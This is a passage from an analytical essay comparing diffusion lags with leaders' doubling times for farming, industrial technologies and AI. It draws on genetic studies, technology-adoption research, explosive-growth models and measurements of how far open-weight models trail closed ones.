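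When Hanson wrote, 20–50% was a reasonable reading of the genetic evidence. Pinhasi and colleagues reported that some studies put the Near Eastern farmers' contribution to the European gene pool at 20–22% and others at 50% or more. Later migration makes the question harder to answer from the DNA of living Europeans. About 5,000 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea began spreading across Europe and mixing with the farmers. *Factor analysis of ancient population genomic samples* estimates farmer ancestry in Bronze Age England at 40% by one method and 47% by another. Both estimates are within Hanson's range, but nearly all the remaining ancestry came from the steppe and only about a tenth from hunter-gatherers.

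*Bayesian estimation of partial population continuity using ancient DNA* gives a much lower figure, estimating from a simulation that early farmers contributed only 25% of the central European gene pool. But the simulation leaves out the later steppe migration. The larger genome studies deserve more weight because they can separate the different ancestries.

Foragers could have made up a much larger share of the farming population if they had learned to farm only a little faster. LaPolice and colleagues simulated farmers and foragers who move, have children and compete for food, with some foragers learning to farm. The simulations fit the ancient DNA best when about one farmer in a thousand converts a forager each year. In a simplified version of the landscape, farmer ancestry ends up below half across most of the area once the rate exceeds three in a thousand. Farming still advances at about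 the same speed, because it spreads mainly through the farmers' own population growth. The speed of spread is therefore a poor guide to who benefits.

Whether the farming boom was local depends on whether we mean by place or by descent. Farming reached almost all of Europe, and several other parts of the world developed it independently, so the boom wasn't confined to one place. It was much more local by descent, because most farmers in western Europe were descendants of people who had farmed in Anatolia. The lag ratio assumes that followers eventually take up the new way of growing, but many of Europe's foragers had few descendants who did.

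Even the farmers' descendants didn't always keep their gains. Denmark's first farming society lasted only about 1,000 years before immigrants with steppe ancestry rapidly replaced it, according to *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*. A thousand years is roughly one doubling time of the farming economy.

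## What was the ratio for industry?

The lag ratio for industry averaged about 1.3, because countries took up new technologies about 45 years after their invention, while income per person in the leading economies doubled roughly every 35 years. The ratio fell steeply over time, from nearly 4 in one slow case of steamship adoption to about 0.3 for personal computers. The income gap between Western countries and the rest almost quadrupled between 1820 and 2000, although judging by these ratios, poor countries should have been closing it by the late twentieth century. The gap grew partly because many countries that had a technology used far less of it than Western countries did.

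### The lag

Industry arrived as a long series of separate technologies, so its lag has to be an average. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, electricity, cars and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

The two economists inferred the year each technology reached each country from the shape of the curve of its annual use, measured by figures such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of cars. In their model, a technology comes as a stream of improved versions. The first few versions greatly increase what producers can do with it and later ones add less, so use grows quickly at first and then at a slower, steady rate. The more sharply growth in use is still slowing, the more recently the country must have started using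 the technology.

Comin and Hobijn first fitted this curve to American data, which they trusted most. They assumed the curve bends the same way in every country, and then found the starting year that best matched each country's figures. For steam and motor ships, their 2008 draft gives 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The size of the fleet doesn't affect the date. Japan had more shipping than Argentina but gets a later date because its fleet was growing more steeply.

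The method fails for about a third of cases. The draft had enough data for 1,278 combinations of country and technology, but kept only 836. Most of the rejected estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before anyone invented it. In some cases the records began too late, and in others a civil war or decolonisation had distorted them. Comin and Hobijn suspect that missing data on older technologies make the lags of poor countries look shorter than they were.

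Later studies give similar averages:

- Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found 44 years for 25 technologies in 132 countries. In a revised version of the same paper, Comin and Mestieri (2017) found 42.
- Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), found 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. They added mobile networks, solar and wind power, and electric cars.

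The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because all these studies use much the same method and overlapping data.

All of them also found that lags fell over time. In the 2008 draft, a technology invented ten years later spread about four years faster, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology. Comin and Mestieri Ferrer report that steam and motor ships reached Indonesia 131 years later than Britain, while computers reached Vietnam only 11 years later than the United States. These findings don't establish whether lags fell because growth had sped up.

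Some recent technologies still have long lags. Fink and colleagues report an average lag of 6 years for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks, but 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power. Because the last two lags are counted from the date of invention, they are a poor measure of how far countries fell behind one another. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a prototype that General Motors built in 1973. Almost every country in their sample adopted it between 33 and 40 years later, so those countries were within about seven years of one another.

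The lag ratio uses the delay behind the leader rather than the invention. The first American patent for a steamboat dates from 1788, so the United States was 25 years behind the invention. Argentina was 55 years behind the United States, Japan 88 and Nigeria 146.

We can make the same correction for whole groups of countries. Comin and Mestieri fitted one trend to 17 rich countries, including Japan, that they call Western, and another to the rest of the world. The table gives the lags these trends imply.

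| Year of invention | Typical lag, Western countries | Typical lag, other countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 42 years |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 14 years |
| 1970 | 12 years | 16 years | 4 years |

Averages counted from invention therefore overstate how long followers waited after the leaders had a technology, especially for recent inventions. But they also understate the diffusion lag, because they measure the time until a technology arrived, not the time until followers' use of it was comparable to the leaders'.

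### The doubling time

Forethought estimates that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. Comin and Mestieri use a long-run growth rate of 2% a year for Western countries, which doubles income per person every 35 years. The table divides the lags by each of these doubling times, and by 15 years, the world economy's doubling time when Hanson wrote.

| Case | Lag | Ratio, doubling in 35 years | Ratio, doubling in 30 years | Ratio, doubling in 15 years |
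|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, Comin and Hobijn | 45 years | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Average, Fink and colleagues | 41 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Steam and motor ships, Britain to Indonesia | 131 years | 3.7 | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| Computers, United States to Vietnam | 11 years | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

World output is the wrong measure, although it gives a ratio more than twice as high. It also grows when followers catch up or poor countries' populations rise, and neither puts the leader further ahead. Rapid growth in Japan and later China shortened the world's doubling time while reducing the United States' lead.

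The farming ratio of 3.3 uses world growth, because nobody has a separate figure for the Near East. On the same basis, the ratio for industry is 3.0. The apparent fall from about 3 to 1.3 comes mostly from the change of measure, so it is weak evidence that industry was less local than farming.

The ratio also depends on whether we use total output or output per person. A country's share of world output depends on its total output, which grows with its population as well as with output per person. At 3% a year, the current growth rate that Forethought uses in an example, total output doubles in about 23 years and the average ratio is close to 2. To compare living standards, we need output per person, which gives a ratio of 1.3.

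The leaders also grew more slowly at first. In Comin and Mestieri Ferrer's simulation of the past two centuries, rich economies take about a hundred years to reach 2% growth. If income per person in the leading economy grew by only 1% a year while steamships were spreading, it doubled every 70 years, and the ratio for Britain and Indonesia was 1.9 instead of 3.7. In that case, the ratio fell about sixfold between steamships and computers, while the lag fell twelvefold.

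With the corrected lags for whole groups and a doubling time of 35 years, the ratio between Western countries and the rest was 1.2 for technologies invented in 1820, 0.4 for those invented in 1900 and 0.1 for those invented in 1970. If the follower differed from the leader only by the delay, a ratio of 1.2 would make the leader 2.3 times as rich as the follower, and a ratio of 0.1 would make it less than 10% richer.

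Comin and Hobijn tested how well adoption delays predict actual incomes, using what amounts to the pure-delay formula with a doubling time of 35 years. Differences in these delays accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. The predicted gaps were about the right size among rich industrial countries, but the real gaps for poor countries were much larger than predicted.

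### Arrival and intensity of use

Poor countries were further behind than their lags suggest because they used less of each technology after it arrived. Comin and Mestieri measure this by the intensity of use, which is how much of a technology a country uses relative to the size of its economy, compared with the Western average and after allowing for when the country started using it. For example, a country with low intensity has few cars even for an economy of its size.

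Intensity averaged 47% of the Western level across all countries and technologies in the sample. It was 27% for cars, 55% for personal computers and about 75% for steam and motor ships.

Although adoption lags converged, non-Western countries used newer technologies less intensively relative to the West. Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend for their intensity of use falls from 55% of the Western level for technologies invented in 1820 to 26% for those invented in 1970. The actual decline was less smooth, since relative intensity was higher for personal computers than for cars. They also tried modelling a single drop around 1860. The steady decline fitted somewhat better, but both gave similar results for income.

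Many things can keep the use of a technology low. Cars need roads, and firms need credit to buy machines. Taxes can make equipment expensive, and groups that stand to lose from a technology may persuade the government to restrict it. Comin and Hobijn cite the economic historian Gregory Clark, who compared cotton spinning in nineteenth-century India and Massachusetts. Clark argued that differences in how intensively the two places used the technology were central to the gap in their productivity.

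To estimate how much these patterns matter for income, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer put them into a growth model with one rich and one developing economy. In the model, the income gap between the two grew 3.2-fold from 1820, or 80% of the actual increase, which was about fourfold. When they allowed demand for a technology to rise more or less than proportionally with income, the gap grew 2.6-fold, or 67% of the actual increase. Comin and Mestieri's main estimate in the 2017 version falls between these, with a 2.9-fold increase against an actual 3.9-fold one, or 75%.

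Adoption lags account for a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and intensity of use accounts for the divergence in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why intensity diverged. Their measure captures anything that keeps the use of a particular technology low, so it helps locate the source of the income gap but doesn't show what a government could have done about it.

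Coefficient Giving's example of Mali fits this pattern, since Mali's income gap with Britain grew fivefold even though industrial technology eventually arrived. If late arrival were the only cause and income doubled every 35 years, the technology would have had to arrive about 80 years late to widen the gap that much. Even technologies invented in 1820 typically reached non-Western countries only about 40 years after Western ones, and the lag was far shorter for later inventions.

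We can also estimate the ratio for non-Western countries as a whole from incomes. Western countries were 1.9 times as rich as the others in 1820 and 7.2 times as rich in 2000. The gap widened by almost two doublings, which is what a pure delay of nearly 70 years would produce. If "comparable use" means use that produces comparable incomes, the ratio for industry was therefore closer to 2 than to 1.3. But because we derived this figure from the gap, we can't use it to test whether the formula predicts the gap.

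Newer technologies may be breaking the pattern. Fink and colleagues find that intensity in developing economies is 110% of the level in advanced economies for 2G mobile networks, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. These figures measure how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Internet intensity, measured separately, is only about 44%. The network figures suggest that equipment can now reach poor countries quickly, but they are weak evidence that those countries put it to comparable use.

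### Britain's and Western Europe's shares

Forethought reports that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. This is too high. Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001), a standard source, puts Britain's share at 1.1% in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.1% in 1870. The share did rise eightfold between 1500 and 1870, but much of that increase came before steam power and factories. Between 1700 and 1870 it roughly tripled, partly because Britain's population grew faster than the world's.

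Even these numbers are rough. Broadberry warns in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's pre-1870 data contain a large amount of "guesstimation".

The choice between eightfold and threefold matters because Forethought applies Britain's experience to AI. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the United States would produce 72% of world output. With threefold relative growth, it would only just reach half.

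Other countries copied Britain's methods, although Britain banned the export of much of its machinery for a time. By 1998 Britain's share of world output had fallen back to 3.3%, close to its share in 1700. Measured by country, the industrial boom was local for about a century.

Hanson therefore looked at Western Europe as a whole, but even this larger region's share of the world's population fell. In *History of Transition Inequality*, he wrote that the share was about 18% in 1500 and is about 4% today. Maddison's figures show a smaller fall, from about 13% in 1500 to under 7% in 1998.

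Many descendants of Western Europeans now live elsewhere, especially in the Americas. Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of the people alive today descend from the Western Europeans of 1500, and concluded that their share had grown by a factor of less than 2.5. An increase from 18% to 50% is a factor of 2.8, but either gain is small compared with the first farmers' gain. Their descendants made up most of the population across much of Europe.

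In industry, unlike farming, the leaders gained mainly in income per person. If incomes were similar everywhere in 1500, Western Europe, with 18% of the world's people, produced about 18% of world output. If it now has 4% of the world's people and they are seven times as rich as everyone else, it produces a little under a quarter. Its share of output has therefore risen only slightly, because the fall in its share of population offset most of the rise in its relative income.

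The boom looks much more local if we include the countries that Western Europeans settled. In Maddison's figures, Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together produced about a quarter of world output in 1820 and 55% in 1913. Some of this increase came from migration and new farmland rather than industry. In 1998 these countries still produced about 46% of world output, with less than an eighth of the world's people.

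## How fast could an AI economy double?

Axios reported in November 2026 that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, a pace that would double it in about 16 years. One quarter is a poor guide to long-run growth, and at 3% a year, doubling takes 23 years. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work that people do, the best-grounded estimates are that the economy would double every one to two years with today's production methods. Doubling in weeks would require much better machines, and even doubling every one to two years would come only after several years of build-up.

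### Machines that make machines

Building more factories does little for growth today, because nobody would be free to staff them. Binder (2026) says in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that labour matters at least as much to production as machines do, but a country can't get more labour by reinvesting its output.

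AI could remove this limit. A country could spend part of its output on chips and robots that do the work of additional people, then spend part of the extra output on more chips and robots. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all production, including making more machines, even if people still did the research.

The speed of this loop depends on how much a machine costs, how long it takes to build and how long it lasts. Suppose a machine makes new machines worth its own cost every year. If the new machines started work at once and never wore out, the stock would double in about eight months rather than a year, because they would help make the next ones. If machines take six months to build and last ten years on average, doubling takes 13 months.

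More generally, let r be the value of the new machines that one machine makes in a year, divided by its own cost. Let b be the build time and N the average life, both in years. The stock then grows at the rate g that solves

g = r × e^(−g × b) − 1/N

and doubles every 0.69/g years. The exponential term is there because a smaller stock of machines, b years ago, paid for the ones that start work today. The table changes one assumption at a time.

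| Case | r | Build time | Average life | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 6 months | 10 years | 13 months |
| Machines cost twice as much | 0.5 | 6 months | 10 years | 26 months |
| Machines cost half as much | 2 | 6 months | 10 years | 8 months |
| Machines cost a tenth as much | 10 | 6 months | 10 years | 3 months |
| Building takes twice as long | 1 | 12 months | 10 years | 17 months |
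| Machines wear out sooner | 1 | 6 months | 2 years | 24 months |

Consuming half of output instead of reinvesting it slows growth as much as doubling the cost of machines would. Making machines cheaper helps less and less if the build time stays the same. For the economy to double every month with a six-month build time, each machine would have to produce new machines worth about 540 times its own cost every year. With a one-month build time, 17 times its cost would be enough.

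### About a year with today's methods

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimated the doubling time from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry uses. In his model, robots and chips replace human workers, and the economy reinvests everything it makes. He then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. At that rate, the economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

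The tables are from 2017, and Binder assumes no new technology. This makes the estimate conservative in one respect, since people designed those production methods around human workers. But he also leaves out the rising cost of raw materials as the best deposits run out. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots would not change the growth rate much, because robots and their chips are a small fraction of total output.

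Binder's figures are for physical output, not GDP. He argues that prices would change so much in an automated economy that GDP would become misleading. Machines and materials would get very cheap, so a country could double its production of them each year while its GDP grew more slowly. Physical output is probably the better measure for military power. But the shares of world output in earlier sections are shares of GDP, and Binder's doubling time may overstate how fast those would change.

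In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reach a similar figure in two simpler ways. The first compares the annual output of US factories with their value. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to add as much value as that capital is worth. If new factories started work immediately, compounding would reduce the doubling time to about 17 months. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this further, and settle on roughly a year or less.

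The second way is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and as well as the best people, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But this price assumes the factories already exist. If robots also have to build new factories quickly, the doubling time rises to one or two years, although cheap AI engineers might bring it down to about a year.

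An economy can take much longer to double than a robot takes to pay for itself. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing workers paid $30 an hour could earn back its price in six weeks, but he estimates that the economy would take about nine times as long to double.

The agreement between Binder and Forethought is also weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and another researcher with suggesting the factory comparison, and both estimates rely on American data about existing capital. The estimates support a doubling time of about a year rather than a month or a decade, but they aren't much more precise than that, and Davidson and Hadshar write "a few years" at one point.

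### The first doubling

A fast-growing sector has little effect on total growth while it is small. Suppose fully automated industry starts at 1% of output and doubles every year while all other output stays constant. The economy then takes almost seven years to double for the first time, but less than two to double again. In Hanson's curve for the industrial era, a fast process likewise takes a long time to outweigh the slow one.

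Binder modelled the build-up in more detail and also found that overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Machine tools would be scarce at first, and investors would bid against each other for construction workers.

Current robot production gives some idea of the starting point. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that production now doubles about every three years on average, and that it can't grow much faster until new factories open. Most parts are not in short supply. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a type of gear, which limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, or about 30 times the current rate. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond.

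Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI could raise output before there are many robots, by directing human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them and coordinate whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-off gain of about tenfold by multiplying a factor of two for better workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers who switch to manual jobs. This is much less certain than the factory estimate. It assumes that the gains multiply and that average firms can become as productive as the best ones without having the same equipment or customers.

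### Faster than a year

Hanson's forecast of a doubling every week to a month comes from extrapolating the size of earlier speed-ups. It includes no explanation of how anyone would build factories that quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu report that in his 2001 economic model of machine intelligence, growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, which would double the economy about every two years. Because there are so few past transitions to extrapolate from, the model is at least as good a guide to the first years of an AI economy as the extrapolation.

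Davidson and Hadshar describe how doublings could become that fast. Products usually get cheaper as people make more of them, and robots that cost half as much can multiply twice as quickly. They estimate from the records of other industries that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, as in the economy as a whole, and the first doubling takes a year. After 12 doublings, which would take a little over five and a half years, there would be about 4,000 times as many robots, and the next doubling would take three weeks.

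This works only if build times shorten along with costs. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories or other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and slow overall growth. They also compare robots with animals to see how fast complex things can reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Doublings in weeks therefore look physically possible, but a robot economy, unlike a rat population, would have to build mines and chip factories to double.

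### When AI also does the research

Erdil and Besiroglu review the arguments for explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30% a year. At that rate output doubles in about 2.6 years or less, so an economy could meet the threshold while growing much more slowly than Binder expects.

Their simplest model assumes no new technology, only a growing number of AI workers. Growth passes 30% if each AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on an estimate of how much computation a human brain does and the price of chips at the time. At that cost, the economy needs to save 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done. If the brain does ten times as much computation as estimated, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save all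 its output. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, so an error of that size would delay 30% growth by about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

In a second model, the additional workers also do research, and a new idea can raise output everywhere at once. Ideas get harder to find over time, which holds growth back. Using an estimate of how much harder they get, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth still speeds up as long as doubling all the machines and AI workers would raise output by at least 60% without any new ideas. Growth is then superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the last, so no single doubling time describes the economy.

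*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several kinds of research, where progress in one can speed up the others. Better software might speed up chip design, for example, and better chips speed up work on software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, growth accelerates without limit and reaches a mathematical singularity within six years.

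No real economy can reach infinite output, so it is best to treat the six years as the time until the model breaks down. The simulation still suggests that growth could take off before robots do most physical work. But the result depends on how much research speeds up when there are more researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the possibility that limits on doing research in parallel would slow the loop. If each experiment depends on the last one, a million AI researchers can't finish a series of experiments much faster than a thousand could.

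### What could keep growth slower

Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, everyone can move into that work, and output can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. This assumes that nothing can substitute for the tasks people do. Erdil and Besiroglu allow some substitution and get larger gains for the same share of human tasks. Output could rise about 100-fold if people still had to do a tenth of tasks, or eightfold if they had to do a quarter and substitution was much weaker. These gains also assume almost unlimited AI labour for the other tasks, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computers at the time could replace at most 100 million workers.

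An eightfold gain is three doublings. After that, the shortage of people would limit growth again. Still, a country that starts with a quarter of world output needs only 1.6 doublings to reach half, so even a short boom could greatly change its share of world output.

Energy and land would limit growth later. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could use about 1,000 times as much energy as it does now and build on about 100 times as much land. If land use grew in line with output, an economy that doubled every year would run out of land in under seven years, and one that doubled every month in under seven months. Growth as fast as Hanson predicts therefore could not last long on Earth without large gains in efficiency.

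Binder thinks oil is the only resource that would run short early. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. An economy that gave up fossil fuels altogether would take closer to two years than one to double.

Regulation could slow growth much more, but only where it applies. Binder expects at least one country to allow automation because the profits and military advantages would be so large. Erdil and Besiroglu also think a lasting worldwide ban would be hard to enforce. If one large country automates while others forbid it, national restrictions could make the boom more local, because the leader's doubling time stays short while the followers' diffusion lag gets longer.

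In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also ask whether computer simulations and different rules could make testing faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Such inventions changed daily life without raising American growth per person much above its usual 2% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of these inventions let a country make more workers.

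Binder argues that slow adoption would delay the boom by a few years at most, and that automated industry can grow without automating doctors or lawyers. This is a good answer to a one-time delay, but if every new mine, power line and factory has to wait for a permit, the delay recurs with each doubling. In the starting case of the worked example, lengthening the build time from six months to three years raises the doubling time from 13 months to 27. Kapoor and colleagues give no doubling time, so it is hard to tell how much slower than Binder they expect growth to be.

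Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of nine objections "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. They still put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, assuming that AI able to do nearly all tasks arrives, because the small chances of each obstacle add up. That estimate is reasonable because the models agree that growth would speed up, but they describe an economy unlike any that economists have observed.

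### Output and capability

AI already improves much faster than the economy grows. Researchers measure its progress in several ways, but the lag ratio uses the doubling time of economic output, so none of the doubling times for AI progress belongs in it.

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson and Hadshar report that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that algorithmic efficiency doubles every year or less. Together, these trends double a fixed budget's effective compute every eight months or less.

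An AI model's task length is the time a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Among models from 2024 and 2025, it doubled about every three and a half months, according to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

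Capabilities have also been improving faster at one leading developer, Anthropic. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at the company in 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, based mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis, and an estimate of 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

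METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research. This is evidence that the research loop has begun to work, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But it doesn't show that the economy is about to double quickly, because a score on the index has no fixed dollar value, and a model can get much better at well-specified tasks without helping much with the rest. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

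Slow economic growth today is only weak evidence against fast growth later. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI takes over tasks at a steady pace, output grows slowly at first and very quickly towards the end, because the last few tasks hold back all the others.

Using the wrong doubling time can greatly distort the estimated gap between leader and follower. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader one year later. If the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every three and a half months, the ratio of lag to doubling time is 3.4, and the leader's models can handle tasks about 11 times as long. If output doubles every 16 years, as in the US economy, the ratio is 0.06, and the leader's output is only about 4% higher. If output doubled every year, the leader's output would be twice the follower's.

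## How long does AI take to spread now?

AI models that anyone can download are about three to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on how researchers measure the lag. Follower countries probably need a few years to use AI as widely as the leading countries do, and building the chip plants and data centres it needs can take more than five years. These lags are all short compared with the 16 years the US economy would take to double at its recent pace. But if the leading economy doubled every three months, even a four-month lag would be longer than one doubling.

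The capability lag is the time a follower takes to get an AI model as capable as one the leader already had. The deployment lag is the time it takes to use an available capability as widely in its economy as the leader does. Deployment also requires chips, data centres and other equipment, and a shortage of these can delay it even when the models are free.

### Capability

Most measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through a service, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, every country with suitable computers can run the model the same day.

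Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. For each day, it takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far and finds the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that model. The day's lag is the time since that date. Epoch AI then averages the daily lags over the period.

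Suppose a company releases a closed model in January and a much better one in March, and by June the best open-weight model only matches the January one. The frontier was last at that level just before the March release, so the lag is three months. Counting from January, when a closed model first reached that level, would give five months instead.

The index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. By this rule, open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. This is a low bar, and the average lag rises to six months if an open model's central score has to be higher than the closed model's.

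In October 2025, Epoch AI had found that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023. The gap in index points also grew, but only from about 7 to 8, and the newer figure has an uncertainty range of 7 to 11. This is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

The lag between countries looks longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, in data that run to about December 2025. The lag ranged from 4 months to 14, reaching its longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this comparison overlaps with the previous one. But the open-weight group also includes American models, such as Meta's Llama series, and in the China comparison, Epoch AI treated two models as equal only if their scores were within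 one point. Both differences probably help explain why the average is seven months rather than three.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and counts from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had replaced it. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Because the lag grows until a better open model appears, a release-day figure understates the usual lag, and an average over time is a better input for the lag ratio. Release-day lags for some earlier models were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

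Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by the length of the tasks they can handle. Open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. In Mozilla's fit, the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is 0.8 doublings and closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If task length doubles every 3.5 months, as it did among models from 2024 and 2025, the same lag means closed models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long.

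The lag also varies by type of task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists this result under October 2026, also gives a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test using photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

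In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months after testing the earlier GLM-5.2, released in June. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model from February, but on simulated networks that require a long series of steps, it only matched one from the previous November. If other kinds of work show the same pattern, the lag for long projects is at the upper end of these ranges. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

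### Private tests and unreleased models

The true capability lag is probably longer than most of these figures. Many benchmarks are public, so developers can train models on the questions or tune them until they score well. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for the public ones.

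A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how many months passed between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open model reaching it. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run Chinese models on another company's servers to keep their questions secret, and technical faults there can lower the scores. It is probably still closer to the truth than the public figure.

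In that analysis, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since on both kinds of benchmark. AISI's results suggest that the lag in cybersecurity has instead shrunk from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for earlier models. The evidence doesn't show a clear trend across all kinds of tasks.

Unreleased models can also make the measured lag too short. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Raschka adds that these companies may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, its lead over outsiders is three months longer than the public record suggests. Followers may have unreleased models too, so the true lag between two developers is longer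 than the measured one only if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does.

For ordinary users abroad, the lag can be much shorter than any of these figures. A firm in Brazil doesn't need a Brazilian or open-weight model if it can buy access to the best closed one on the day of its release. The open-weight lag matters most when a company or government withholds that access, or when a country wants AI that nobody else can switch off.

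Followers have stayed this close with far less computing power, which suggests that capability can spread faster than the hardware behind it. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). That is a gap of more than three doublings, yet Zhipu AI's GLM models are only months behind, perhaps partly because of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

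### Deployment

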